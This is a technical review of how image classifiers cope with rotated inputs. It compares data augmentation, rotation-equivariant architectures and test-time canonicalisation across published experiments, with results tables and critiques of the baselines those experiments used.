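When a square picture is turned by 45 degrees, about 17% of it falls outside the frame and an equal area is left empty in the corners. Most experiments fill the corners with black, which a network may learn to rely on. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) also tried filling them with a mirror image of the picture's edge. Networks trained with one filling lost a lot of accuracy when tested with the other, while training on a random mix of the two did about as well in each test as the better of the single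 fillings. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) instead blacks out everything outside a circle, so that the outline is the same at every angle. A circle that just touches the edges discards about 21% of each picture. Quarter turns avoid the problem because a square picture still fits its frame.

The experiments below all rotated the whole photograph, which is easier than rotating only the object because software doesn't have to cut the object out and fill the hole behind it. A network that did well in them might still fail when the object is rotated but the background is not, as with a toppled mug in an upright kitchen.

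The last choice is which of the turned copies to train on. In worst-of-10 training, the software draws ten random versions of each image, runs the network on all of them and trains only on the version with the highest loss. The average over angles in the usual objective becomes an approximate maximum:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j=1,\dots,10} L(f(T_{ij}x_i), y_i)$$

Here $T_{i1}, \dots, T_{i10}$ are the ten random transformations of image $x_i$. Engstrom and colleagues report that this training takes about six times as long as normal training.

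### Small turns and shifts

The early experiments used networks that are now old, but they established most of what people still say about augmentation. Engstrom and colleagues allowed turns of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height. They tested each network on untouched images and on randomly turned and shifted ones. They also ran a search over 775 combinations of turn and shift, and counted an image as correct only if the network got every combination right. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

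| Training | Untouched | Random turn and shift | Worst of 775 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random turns and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Ordinary augmentation does not seem worthwhile here. It raised accuracy on randomly transformed images by 5 points, but it barely changed worst-case accuracy and lowered accuracy on untouched images by 10 points. Worst-of-10 training gave higher accuracy than ordinary augmentation on every measure and did not reduce accuracy on untouched images.

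Ordinary augmentation worked much better on easier data. It raised worst-case accuracy from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and from 26% to 96% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

The 10-point loss on ImageNet is odd because the augmented network did worse on untouched images than on transformed ones. Learning to expect black edges doesn't seem to explain this, since the same reversal appeared when Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around every image, in training and testing, so that rotation cut nothing off. The worst-of-10 network also trained only on transformed images, and it didn't have this problem. So training on rotated images doesn't have to cause the loss, though the reason for it is unclear.

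The test with black borders also ruled out the simplest explanation of the original failures, that rotating and shifting the image pushes part of the object out of the frame. With the whole image still visible, the standard network's accuracy on randomly transformed images was even lower, at 46.6%.

Accuracy improved further when, at test time, the software classified several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each image and took the most common label. Together with worst-of-10 training, this raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet to 56%, still 20 points below the accuracy on unaltered images. The extra copies multiply the computation needed for every classification.

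### The full circle

In *Training or Architecture?*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images rotated by any angle and tested them at every whole degree. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over all angles rose from 40.1% to 76.0%, while upright accuracy fell from 94.0% to 85.5%. The gap between the two shrank from 54 points to 10, mostly because accuracy on rotated images improved. Results were similar on photographs of 200 bird species, where average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 70.1% and upright accuracy fell from 77.4% to 69.9%.

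Average accuracy over angles hides a lot of inconsistency. The augmented CIFAR-10 network classified only 44.7% of the images correctly at all 360 angles. That is far better than the 1.3% for ordinary training, but the network still failed on more than half of the images at one or more angles.

Augmentation did not help with photographs of skin lesions, which have no natural "up". Ordinary training already gave 91.7% averaged over all angles, and training with augmentation gave 90.8%.

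Training on the worst angles was less successful here than it was with small tilts. On CIFAR-10 it cut accuracy on upright images to 69.3%, and its average accuracy over all angles was 68.5%, below that of plain augmentation. However, it raised the share of images classified correctly at every angle to 50.2%. The improvement that Engstrom and colleagues found, with little loss of accuracy, seems to depend on a narrow range of rotations.

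Gandikota and colleagues' own method is a form of canonicalisation. In both training and testing, it rotates each image until the average brightness gradient points upwards, then classifies it with an ordinary network. Its accuracy was 84.1% averaged over all angles and 88.0% on upright images, both higher than with augmentation.

Quiroga, Ronchetti and colleagues (2023) are more favourable to augmentation in *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without rotating the training images through the full circle. On MNIST, augmentation lowered accuracy on upright digits by 1 to 2 points, while networks trained without it lost about 55 points on rotated ones. The drop on upright images from augmentation was larger for CIFAR-10.

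Quiroga and colleagues then compared augmentation with two changes to the network. One added a spatial transformer, a small extra network that predicts how far to rotate the image back before classification. The other used Cohen and Welling's group convolution. When all the networks were trained on rotated images, neither change noticeably improved on augmentation alone, and the researchers conclude that augmentation's only drawback is longer training.

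That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The networks were simple even by 2023 standards, and one of the CIFAR-10 designs reached about 80% accuracy after shortened training, compared with 91% for its original version. Quiroga and colleagues also used test accuracy to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate the results. Perhaps more usefully, they found that retraining only some of the later layers of a trained network recovered much of its accuracy on rotated digits, so an existing classifier may not need full retraining.

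### Recent networks on larger photographs

The cleanest recent numbers come from *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026), which proposes an equivariant network but also reports how its ordinary counterpart responds to augmentation. The ordinary network, VMamba-T, processes an image as sequences of patches. It trained from scratch on ImageNet-100, a subset with 130,000 training photographs in 100 classes, with four ranges of rotation:

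| Range in training | Upright | Turned 90° | Turned 180° | Turned 270° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.0% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 76.8% |
| ±30° | 87.8% | 77.8% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| ±120° | 86.5% | 84.2% | 79.1% | 83.3% |
| ±180° | 86.5% | 85.3% | 85.2% | 85.0% |

Training with the full range of rotations cut the gap between upright accuracy and average accuracy on the three turns from 11.9 points to 1.3. About 9 points of the cut came from better accuracy on turned photographs and 1.5 from worse accuracy on upright ones. On these figures, augmentation raises overall accuracy only if more than about one photograph in seven is turned that far. That proportion is normal for some uses, such as a camera on a tumbling drone, but very unusual for holiday pictures.

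The range of rotations used in training matters, as the training objective would suggest. Training with small tilts barely helped with images rotated by a quarter turn. Training with rotations of up to 120 degrees in either direction gave most of the benefit at 90 and 270 degrees, but less than half of it at 180 degrees, which is outside that range.

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, found a much larger drop in accuracy. They trained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, from scratch on nine datasets, with and without random quarter turns. Augmentation lowered accuracy on the ordinary validation images by 7.7 points on average. Quarter turns produce no black corners and need no interpolation, so neither can be the cause.

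The losses were 13 points on aircraft models and 15 on household and office objects, but under 1 point on food photographs and on tissue slides. Dataset size probably explains part of this difference. The nine training sets ranged from 3,300 images to 262,000, and a network that has to learn four orientations from a few thousand images has fewer examples of each. The networks were also weak because they were trained from scratch. ConvNeXt scored 56% on pet breeds this way and 96% after pretraining on ImageNet. Most people would start from a pretrained network, and the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy they would lose with augmentation.

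Zaheer and colleagues report 72.1% accuracy on the full ImageNet for a small vision transformer trained with rotations and reflections. They don't report a matching figure for training without them, so any loss of accuracy is unknown.

Training on more data may reduce the need for augmentation, but the evidence is mixed and comes from tasks other than classification. *Who Handles Orientation?* (2026) studies networks that find matching points in two photographs of the same scene. An older matcher trained on a small dataset lost 52 points when one test set was rotated, while a recent one trained without rotation lost 2. Even so, adding rotation to the training greatly improved scores on rotated pairs and slightly lowered them on upright pairs.

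However, DINOv2, a widely used network pretrained on a very large set of unlabelled images, is still sensitive to rotation. *What DINO saw* (2026) used its features to identify which object each pixel belongs to. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 0.76 to 0.46 when the photographs were rotated by 90 degrees. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the features of upright and rotated photographs in four large pretrained networks. The similarity fell as the rotation angle increased in all four, most steeply in DINOv2.

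### Invariance close to the training images

A network can score well on rotated test photographs without having learned a general rule about rotation. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment on shifts and changes of size rather than rotation. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shifted or rescaled 1,000 ImageNet photographs by a single pixel, a change that people can't see. In some tests, the networks' labels changed for up to 30% of the photographs.

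Training on random crops had already exposed these networks to each photograph at many positions and sizes. Azulay and Weiss give two reasons why that wasn't enough. First, convolutional networks skip positions between layers to save computation, so a shift of one pixel can change which parts of a pattern they sample. Second, augmentation teaches invariance only for pictures similar to those in the training set.

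Several results support the second explanation. When a photograph nearly filled the frame, as in training, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time. When the same photographs were shrunk to less than half that width and surrounded by black, the change altered the newer networks' labels about 30% of the time. Photographs that closely resembled training images were almost unaffected, while the labels of unusual ones changed as often as those of the shrunken ones. Nearly all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the face, so a network can do well in training without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner.

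Azulay and Weiss then varied the augmentation on CIFAR-10. A network trained on shrunken and shifted pictures was stable mainly on shrunken pictures, and one trained on enlarged pictures was stable mainly on enlarged ones. They found no sign that either network had learned to handle shifts in general.

These percentages are not results about rotation. But if rotation works the same way, a network trained on rotated copies of ordinary mug photographs will recognize rotated copies of other ordinary mug photographs, and might still fail on a rotated photograph of a mug taken from below. The VMamba figures are consistent with this, because those test photographs were ordinary too.

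Changes to the architecture helped somewhat. Blurring each layer's output before skipping positions reduced failures on shrunken photographs to about 15%. A network that never skips positions was exactly invariant to shifts on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as an ordinary one, but Azulay and Weiss thought it required too much computation for large images.

### Classes that lose accuracy

A small average drop in accuracy can hide a large drop for a few classes. Balestriero and colleagues reported in 2022 that strong augmentation lowered accuracy on some ImageNet classes by as much as 20%, even when it raised the average. This would be a serious objection to using augmentation in any system where those classes matter.

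In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found that faulty labels account for much of the accuracy that some classes lose under augmentation. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although many show several objects or fit several classes. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored ResNet-50 with newer annotations that accept any correct label. The average loss for the 50 classes that augmentation had hurt most shrank from 5% to 1%, and the number of classes losing more than 4% fell from 83 to 37. Accuracy on "barn spider" had dropped from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but it was highest under the strongest augmentation when scored with the new ones.

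Some of the remaining losses are real. The augmentation in these experiments was random cropping, and a tight crop of a car can look just like a photograph of a wheel. The network learns to label such crops "car" and then gets real wheel photographs wrong. The harm to "wheel" comes from the cropped cars, which explains why other classes still got worse when Balestriero and colleagues augmented only the classes that augmentation helps. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted augmentation for the classes that the network had begun to predict too often, and accuracy on the affected group rose by 2.5%.

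These numbers measure the harm from cropping, not rotation. Rotation should cause errors by the same mechanism, since a rotated six can look like a nine much as a cropped car can look like a wheel. Few household objects can be confused this way, so rotation probably harms individual classes less than cropping does, but this is a guess without measurements.

### Resistance to pixel attacks

Rotation augmentation can also make a network more vulnerable to pixel attacks, which change every pixel by a tiny amount chosen to make the classifier fail. The usual defence is to train on attacked images. In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues combined this defence with rotation augmentation on CIFAR-10, using VGG16, an older convolutional network. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, and the rotations covered the full 360 degrees.

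| Training | Upright | Random turn | Pixel attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Turned images | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Attacked images | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Turned and attacked images | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Turned and attacked, in stages | 65.0% | 61.4% | 36.0% |

Training for both kinds of robustness at once gave less of each than training for that kind alone, and it lowered accuracy on upright images by 38 points. When the network was trained for one after the other, it lost most of what it had learned first. The last row shows Kamath and colleagues' partial remedy, which starts with smaller rotations and weaker attacks and increases both during training. It improved all three figures over the simple combination, but each stayed well below the best value in its column.

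Kamath and colleagues also prove that the conflict is unavoidable in an artificial dataset. One feature there matches the label with probability $p$, and many others carry faint clues in a pattern that a turn rearranges. If a classifier is right on a fraction $s$ of turned inputs, then its accuracy under attack is at most

$$1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\,s$$

For example, with $p = 0.8$, a classifier that correctly classifies 97% of rotated inputs can correctly classify at most 76% of attacked ones. The proof shows that such a conflict can exist, but not that it must occur in photographs. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives a related argument for shifts.

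This loss of resistance to pixel attacks is small for most users, because an ordinary classifier has almost no resistance to strong attacks to begin with. Augmentation does reduce resistance to weak attacks somewhat. Kamath and colleagues found that a change of only 2 brightness steps altered the label of over half the pictures for a network trained on the full circle of rotations. The conflict matters mainly to people who expect both attacks and rotated objects, and who would otherwise have trained on attacked images. They can't rely on that training to handle rotation either. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a network trained against pixel attacks classified 62.9% of randomly rotated images correctly, compared with 75.4% for a standard network.

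### Objects turned in depth

Engstrom, Gandikota, Quiroga, Kamath and their colleagues all rotated flat images, as did the VMamba experiment. Azulay and Weiss shifted and resized them, and Hölzl and colleagues studied the loss in performance on ordinary images. These experiments are strong evidence that augmentation can recover most of the accuracy lost to in-plane rotation, but they don't test objects seen from a new side.

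Augmentation could still help a little on controlled-pose tests. Any pose combines the camera's viewing direction with an in-plane rotation. If the training photographs include a few chairs seen from above, augmentation adds that view at every in-plane angle. A higher ObjectNet score after augmentation is therefore plausible, but it wouldn't show that the network had learned anything about unfamiliar sides of an object.

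Augmentation can include out-of-plane rotations when the input contains the whole object. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) tests classifiers on point clouds, which are lists of points on an object's surface in three dimensions. Software can rotate a point cloud about any axis, so out-of-plane examples are as easy to make as in-plane ones. The paper trains five standard networks on rotations about all three axes, with an added penalty for inconsistent answers. The networks still did worse than a rotation-invariant network, but by about the same amount at every angle, so no range of poses was especially hard any more. For at least one of the five, accuracy on unrotated shapes fell from 95.0% to 84.7%.

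## Experiments with rotation-equivariant networks

Networks with built-in rotation symmetry classify photographs turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as well as upright ones, and the best recent designs lose little or no accuracy on upright photographs. Augmentation has not achieved both results. But these experiments only rotated whole photographs in the plane. None of the three 2026 designs discussed below was published with a test on objects in controlled poses, so nobody knows how much they help with, for example, a mug seen from below.

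### From digits and tissue to ImageNet

For years, researchers tested equivariant networks mainly on small images with no natural "up". Two common choices were rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits at random angles, and PatchCamelyon, a set of 327,000 images of breast tissue that a network has to classify as tumour or non-tumour. Researchers used small images partly because an equivariant network keeps a feature map for each angle, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of angles.

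Zaheer and colleagues built REViT, a transformer without position encodings, and first ran it on the same tests. Its self-attention compares patches across orientations as well as positions. Making it equivariant to quarter turns raised accuracy on the tissue images from 86.4% to 90.4%, and adding mirror reflections raised it to 90.8%. A group-convolutional network with the same symmetries reached 88.4%. On CIFAR-10, the two symmetries together raised REViT's accuracy by 3.5 points.

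Using more than four angles improved accuracy very little. On rotated digits, accuracy was 98.7% with four angles, 98.9% with eight, 99.0% with twelve and 98.9% with sixteen. The amount of computation grew with the number of angles. Four angles required four times as much as the version without rotation symmetry, and eight required eight times as much.

The digit results also show that comparisons with augmentation can easily mislead. An ordinary vision transformer trained on rotated and shifted digits scored 91.7%, and an eight-angle REViT scored 98.0%. But a REViT with no rotation symmetry scored 96.0%, so about two thirds of the lead came from something other than rotation symmetry. Convolutional attention alone doesn't explain it, because an augmented transformer with it scored only 91.5%.

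### REViT's baseline on ImageNet

Zaheer and colleagues then trained a larger REViT on ImageNet and compared it with an equivariant ResNet and with ViT-S, a small standard vision transformer that they trained with rotations and flips. The first three rows below show their results. The last three rows are from Fu and colleagues, who made a standard transformer's position encodings equivariant instead of removing them. DeiT-S has the same architecture as ViT-S but a better training recipe.

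| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S, trained with rotations and flips | 22M | 72.08% |
| Equivariant ResNet | 11M | 77.37% |
| REViT | 18M | 79.27% |
| ViT-S, ordinary training | 22M | 78.23% |
| DeiT-S, ordinary training | 22M | 79.90% |
| Equivariant ViT-S | 17M | 78.69% |

REViT scores 7.2 points higher than the ViT-S it was compared with, but only 1.0 point higher than Fu and colleagues' ordinary ViT-S and 0.6 points lower than their DeiT-S. Fu and colleagues don't say how much rotation, if any, those two networks were trained with, though ordinary training rarely rotates images by more than a small angle. The two teams' training set-ups differ, so gaps of a point or less between their results mean little.

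The augmented ViT-S is a reasonable baseline for anyone who needs a classifier that handles rotated photographs, because an ordinarily trained ViT-S would lose accuracy on them. But if the question is whether rotation symmetry improves recognition of upright photographs, the augmented network is the wrong comparison. Augmentation lowered its accuracy on upright photographs, and that drop accounts for most of REViT's lead. The evidence supports the claim that REViT is about as accurate as the ordinarily trained network, with somewhat fewer parameters.

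A plain transformer is a weak choice even for testing augmentation. Tuggener, Stadelmann and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation*, trained nine networks on ImageNet with and without full-circle rotation. Training with rotation raised accuracy on rotated photographs by about 15 points on average for the eight convolutional networks, but by only 4 points for the vision transformer. A convolutional network trained with rotation would probably have been a stronger baseline for REViT.

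Zaheer and colleagues did not report accuracy on rotated ImageNet photographs. Accuracy should be almost unchanged for quarter turns, since they tested the ImageNet architecture with random weights and found its output nearly invariant. For angles in between, their evidence comes from the smaller datasets, where REViT gave a randomly rotated or flipped image the same label as the original 97% of the time. An ordinary transformer did so 85% of the time, but it was trained without augmentation.

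### Equivariant versions of existing networks

Making an existing network equivariant while changing as little else as possible isolates the effect of symmetry more cleanly. Fu and colleagues did this for the standard transformer and for Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. They made every component equivariant to quarter turns: the step that converts patches into vectors, the linear maps inside self-attention, the position encodings, the normalization and the changes of resolution.

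On upright ImageNet photographs, this raised the accuracy of the tiny transformer by 0.3 points and the small one by 0.5. The base-size network gained 3.1 points, from 77.2% to 80.3%, with fewer than half the parameters. But the baseline for that gain was probably poorly trained, since the ordinary base-size network scored lower than the ordinary small one. DeiT-B, which is the same size but used the better training recipe, scored 81.8%.

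Swin gained 1.1 points from rotation symmetry, but only 0.1 when the design also included reflections, so adding a symmetry that seems harmless can reduce the gain. Fu and colleagues also tested object detection, segmentation and the sharpening of low-resolution images, mostly with small gains. They didn't run a controlled-pose test.

The best evidence for built-in symmetry comes from *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, because it includes the missing comparison with augmentation. The ordinary VMamba network processes an image's patches in sequence along four fixed paths, so rotating the image changes the order of the patches and therefore the output. The equivariant version uses four paths that map onto one another under 90-degree rotations, and adds an orientation axis to its features.

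On ImageNet-100, the equivariant network scored between 88.4% and 88.6% on photographs that were upright or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, regardless of the range of rotations used in training. By contrast, full-circle augmentation of the ordinary network lowered accuracy on upright photographs by 1.5 points and still left a 1.3-point gap between upright and rotated photographs, as described in the previous section.

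It even scored 0.8 points higher than the ordinary network under the standard training recipe, with 10 million parameters instead of 30 million. That lead is less certain than the other results, because the test set has 5,000 photographs, which gives each score a sampling error of roughly half a point. The architecture guarantees the result at quarter turns, so that result doesn't depend on small differences in score.

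A simpler way to get the same guarantee is to run any network on all four turned copies of a photograph and average the outputs. The VMamba experiments also tested this, with the network narrowed so that four runs took as much arithmetic as one run of the equivariant version. Averaging reached only 84.5%. A full-width network would probably do better, but would take four times the computation. Part of the equivariant design's advantage came from letting features at different orientations interact inside the network. Without that interaction, accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

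In segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, the benefit depended heavily on the kind of image. The smaller equivariant network scored between 0.6 points lower and 0.8 points higher than VMamba on four sets of ordinary photographs, but 6.3 points higher on aerial images of the city of Potsdam. Ordinary photographs have a consistent layout, with sky at the top and road at the bottom. An ordinary network can learn from that layout, while an equivariant one has less freedom to use it. Relying on the layout hurt VMamba when the test photographs were rotated a quarter turn. Its score on one set of everyday scenes fell from 40 to 16, while the equivariant network's stayed at about 40.

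This study, too, has no controlled-pose test of objects.

### The cost in computation

The usual objection to equivariant networks is that they are slow. Zaheer and colleagues acknowledge that REViT takes longer to classify an image than an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters, which they say makes it hard to use where speed matters. The equivariant VMamba nominally needs the same number of arithmetic operations as the original VMamba but runs about 1.2 times slower.

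Equivariance doesn't have to make a network slow, though. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) used the symmetry to reduce computation. Suppose, for example, that a layer takes two features, $a$ and $b$, which swap places when the image is mirrored. An ordinary linear layer with two outputs needs four multiplications. But the features can also be represented by their sum $a+b$, which reflection doesn't change, and their difference $a-b$, which changes sign. An equivariant layer can't mix the two, because they behave differently under reflection, so it can only rescale each one, which takes two multiplications.

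Four quarter turns and their mirror images make eight transformations. For these, the same trick reduces 64 multiplications to 12, and the layer needs an eighth of the parameters. The largest networks that Nordström and colleagues trained used about 40% fewer operations than ordinary networks and matched their accuracy on ImageNet. The saving in time can be smaller because graphics chips also spend time moving data, but this matters less as networks get wider.

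One of the two designs drops the symmetry in its later layers. It keeps much of the saving but loses the guarantee for rotated photographs. A network can therefore benefit from equivariance on ImageNet without being any more robust to rotation.

### Scaling on simulated 3D objects

Many people think built-in symmetry helps only when data or computing power is scarce, since a large enough network will learn the symmetry anyway. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic test of this view, though it did not use photographs.

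Brehmer and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one equivariant to every rotation, shift and reflection in three dimensions. The networks predicted the motion of three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding in a simulator. Each object was a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. The networks received the positions of all the triangles' corners at two moments and predicted their positions at a third. The researchers trained both types of network with $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, trying several network sizes at each amount of compute.

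The equivariant network had about half the error at every budget. The best achievable loss for a budget of $C$ operations fitted these curves:

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}} \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

On these curves, the ordinary network's loss is 2.3 times the equivariant one's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. The gap may not really narrow, because the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap. To match the equivariant network's loss, the ordinary network would need about 20 times as much computation at the smallest budget and 9 times at the largest.

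Those factors greatly overstate the equivariant network's practical advantage. Brehmer and colleagues estimated nominal operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the amount of training data and a constant for each architecture. This formula covers only the main matrix multiplications and in effect assumes that the hardware always works at the same speed. In practice, the equivariant network splits its work into many small operations that leave the graphics chip partly idle, and the main processor has trouble issuing them fast enough. Two networks with the same nominal count could differ by up to a factor of ten in actual training time. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most or all of the equivariant network's advantage. Better software might recover some of that time, but nobody has shown how much.

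Augmentation can make up for the extra data an ordinary network needs, but in this experiment it didn't make up for the extra computation. With the computing budget fixed at $10^{18}$ operations, the ordinary network did much worse than the equivariant one when it had few distinct examples. Rotating and shifting the examples differently on each pass closed this gap, provided that training ran for thousands of passes. When there was so much data that the network saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network was still ahead.

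Little of this applies to photographs. A mesh, like the point clouds in the previous section, contains the whole object, so software can turn it about any axis. The physics is also symmetric, so if the scene and the direction of gravity turn together, the correct answer turns with them. With a photograph, this works only for in-plane rotation, as the section on mathematics explains. Most photographs are also upright, so a network that treats all angles alike may lose useful information.

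The compute budgets were also small. Brehmer and colleagues estimate that training the largest language models of the time took about $10^{25}$ operations, a million times their own maximum, and they make no claim about budgets between the two.

### Turning the photograph back

Canonicalisation corrects the classifier's input instead of changing the classifier. Tuggener and colleagues call their version artificial mental rotation, after the psychological finding that people take longer to decide whether two figures have the same shape the further one is rotated relative to the other.

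The method adds a small module to a trained classifier. The module uses features from several depths of the classifier to predict the photograph's angle as one of 360 whole degrees. Training it requires no new labels, because the software rotates each upright photograph by a random angle and the module learns to predict that angle. The classifier's weights stay fixed. At test time, the system predicts the photograph's angle, rotates it back to upright and classifies the result.

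Averaged over nine networks on ImageNet, accuracy on upright photographs was 73.0%. Averaged over all angles, it fell to 50.1% with ordinary training. Rotated training gave 64.0%, and the module gave 71.6%, recovering almost all of the loss. A module trained for 5 passes through the data instead of 33 still reached 70.8%.

For the three ResNets among these networks, Tuggener and colleagues calculated what share of photographs must be turned before each remedy improves overall accuracy. The module lowered accuracy on upright photographs by 1.8 points, and its gains offset this loss once about 7.5% of photographs were at random angles. Training on rotated photographs lowered upright accuracy by 7.2 points, and the offsetting share was 30%. The 7.2-point loss is much larger than the 1.5 points in the VMamba experiment. These networks were trained with no augmentation other than rotation, which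 may have made them unusually weak.

A network might detect traces left by the rotation software instead of learning which way up objects should be. To test this, Tuggener and colleagues printed seven ImageNet photographs, turned the prints by hand and photographed each at twelve angles. ResNet-50 classified 57% of the 84 pictures correctly without the module and 96% with it. The sample is tiny, but the result rules out the possibility that the module works only by detecting software traces.

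The module can estimate the angle wrongly, so its correction is not guaranteed. On a dataset of car models, it recovered less of the lost accuracy than on ImageNet (79.6% against 86.7% upright), and with some of the larger networks it did worse on cars that were already nearly upright. It also needs two passes through the classifier and assumes that the picture has one main object. If a mug lies on its side next to an upright kettle, no single rotation of the photograph makes both upright.

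### Foundation models as judges of the pose

Later methods drop the trained angle finder and use a large general-purpose model to decide which version of a picture looks most normal. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, call their method FoCAL. It generates several versions of the input, gives each an "energy", which is low for typical-looking pictures, and passes the version with the lowest energy to the classifier:

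$$t^* = \arg\min_{t} E(t(x))$$

Here $t$ runs over the allowed transformations of picture $x$. The energy $E$ combines two scores. One comes from CLIP and is low when the picture closely matches some known category. The other comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and is low when the model can easily remove noise added to the picture.

This procedure guarantees invariance to quarter turns, whatever the energy function. A photograph and its quarter-turned copy have the same four rotated versions, so, barring ties, the same version has the lowest energy and the classifier receives the same picture. But as Singhal and colleagues point out, an invariant result isn't necessarily correct. If the energy function assigns the lowest energy to upside-down kettles, the classifier will consistently receive kettles upside down.

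Unlike the equivariant networks above, FoCAL is also meant to handle out-of-plane rotation. A generative model generates views of the object from other viewpoints, and the energy function selects one. Singhal and colleagues tested this on rendered 3D objects and on frames from videos that circle real objects, making FoCAL the only single-image method in this section with a viewpoint test. On the hardest rendered views, they report 50% higher accuracy than a fine-tuned CLIP model, whose accuracy dropped steeply as the views got harder.

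The video result is also an improvement over the fine-tuned CLIP model, but it is weaker evidence. The test used frames for which the classifier had given the correct label a probability below 0.3 or 0.5, and almost any change of view is likely to help with frames that a classifier handles poorly. The test also doesn't show how often the method would cause errors on frames that the classifier had labeled correctly.

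The guarantee doesn't hold for out-of-plane views, because it requires reversible transformations and a change of viewpoint can hide surfaces that the new image doesn't let us recover. The generator has to fill in whatever is missing from the image. Given the underside of a mug, it might produce a bowl instead of a mug, and the classifier would then confidently label it "bowl". Singhal and colleagues therefore claim only approximate invariance, in "some easier cases".

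The method also takes a lot of computation. With eight candidate angles, it can try them all. When the space of transformations is continuous, it typically needs 50 to 100 evaluations, each with 5 to 10 steps of the diffusion model, or several hundred passes through a large network for one picture. That might be practical for a robot when its recognition is uncertain, but hardly for every frame.

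### Operators learned from examples

Equivariant networks require the designer to specify the symmetry in advance, and FoCAL requires a generator that can already perform the transformation. Dinh and Deny's latent operators, a form of learned canonicalisation introduced in the section on mathematics, are meant to learn the transformation itself from examples.

Their February 2026 experiment used digits in front of a random checkerboard. Only the digit turned, in steps of 36 degrees, so this is one of the few experiments here in which the object rotates against a fixed background. During training, the network saw two copies of each digit, $x_1$ and $x_2$, turned by $k_1$ and $k_2$ steps. An encoder $f$ converted each copy into a list of 70 numbers, and an operator $\varphi$ acted on that list to undo the turns:

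$$Z_1 = \varphi^{-k_1} f(x_1) \qquad Z_2 = \varphi^{-k_2} f(x_2)$$

Training made $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ more similar, since both should describe the digit in its standard pose, and fitted a classifier to $Z_1$. Although training used only the five angles from −72 to 72 degrees, accuracy was nearly constant across all ten test angles.

The operator can extrapolate because a step is the same operation from any starting angle. If $\varphi$ correctly represents the step from 36 to 72 degrees, then applying it again should represent the step to 108 degrees, an angle absent from training. Dinh and Deny also trained the network on digits shifted only horizontally or only vertically and found that it could handle most combinations of the two.

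Dinh and Deny fixed the operator in advance in one version and had the network learn it in another, with slightly more variable results. The learned version had one hint, a penalty that pushed the operator towards leaving the list unchanged after 70 applications. Dinh and Deny say they didn't have to match this number to the true period of ten steps. But 70 is a multiple of ten, so the penalty was compatible with the true period. Trying a number that isn't a multiple of ten, such as 67, would help test their claim.

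Dinh and Deny say that no one has shown such methods to scale to large and complex datasets outside the training range. They don't know how far beyond the training angles an operator stays reliable, or at which layer of a deep network it should go. A single linear layer was enough for flat digits. Out-of-plane rotation would need more, although they cite a 2020 system that used a latent operator to draw objects from new viewpoints.

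The training formula also contains $k_1$ and $k_2$, so training requires knowing how far each object has turned. This is known when software applies the rotation, but out-of-plane rotation requires several views of each object with known poses. The method could reduce the number of views that multiview training needs, but it would still need multiple views of each object.

### Building symmetry in or learning it

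The case for building in-plane rotation symmetry into networks is now fairly strong. In the VMamba comparison, the equivariant network was more accurate than the one trained with augmentation at every angle in the table, including on upright images, and *Quick ViTs* weakens the claim that symmetry must require extra computation. Brehmer and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some of this advantage to last. Training narrows down a set of possible functions, and an equivariant network starts with a smaller set that still contains the right answer, so it can use all its training to learn the rest of the problem.

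That argument depends on the task having rotational symmetry. Tasks with satellite and tissue images have it, but tasks with street scenes have it only partly, which fits the small and mixed results there.

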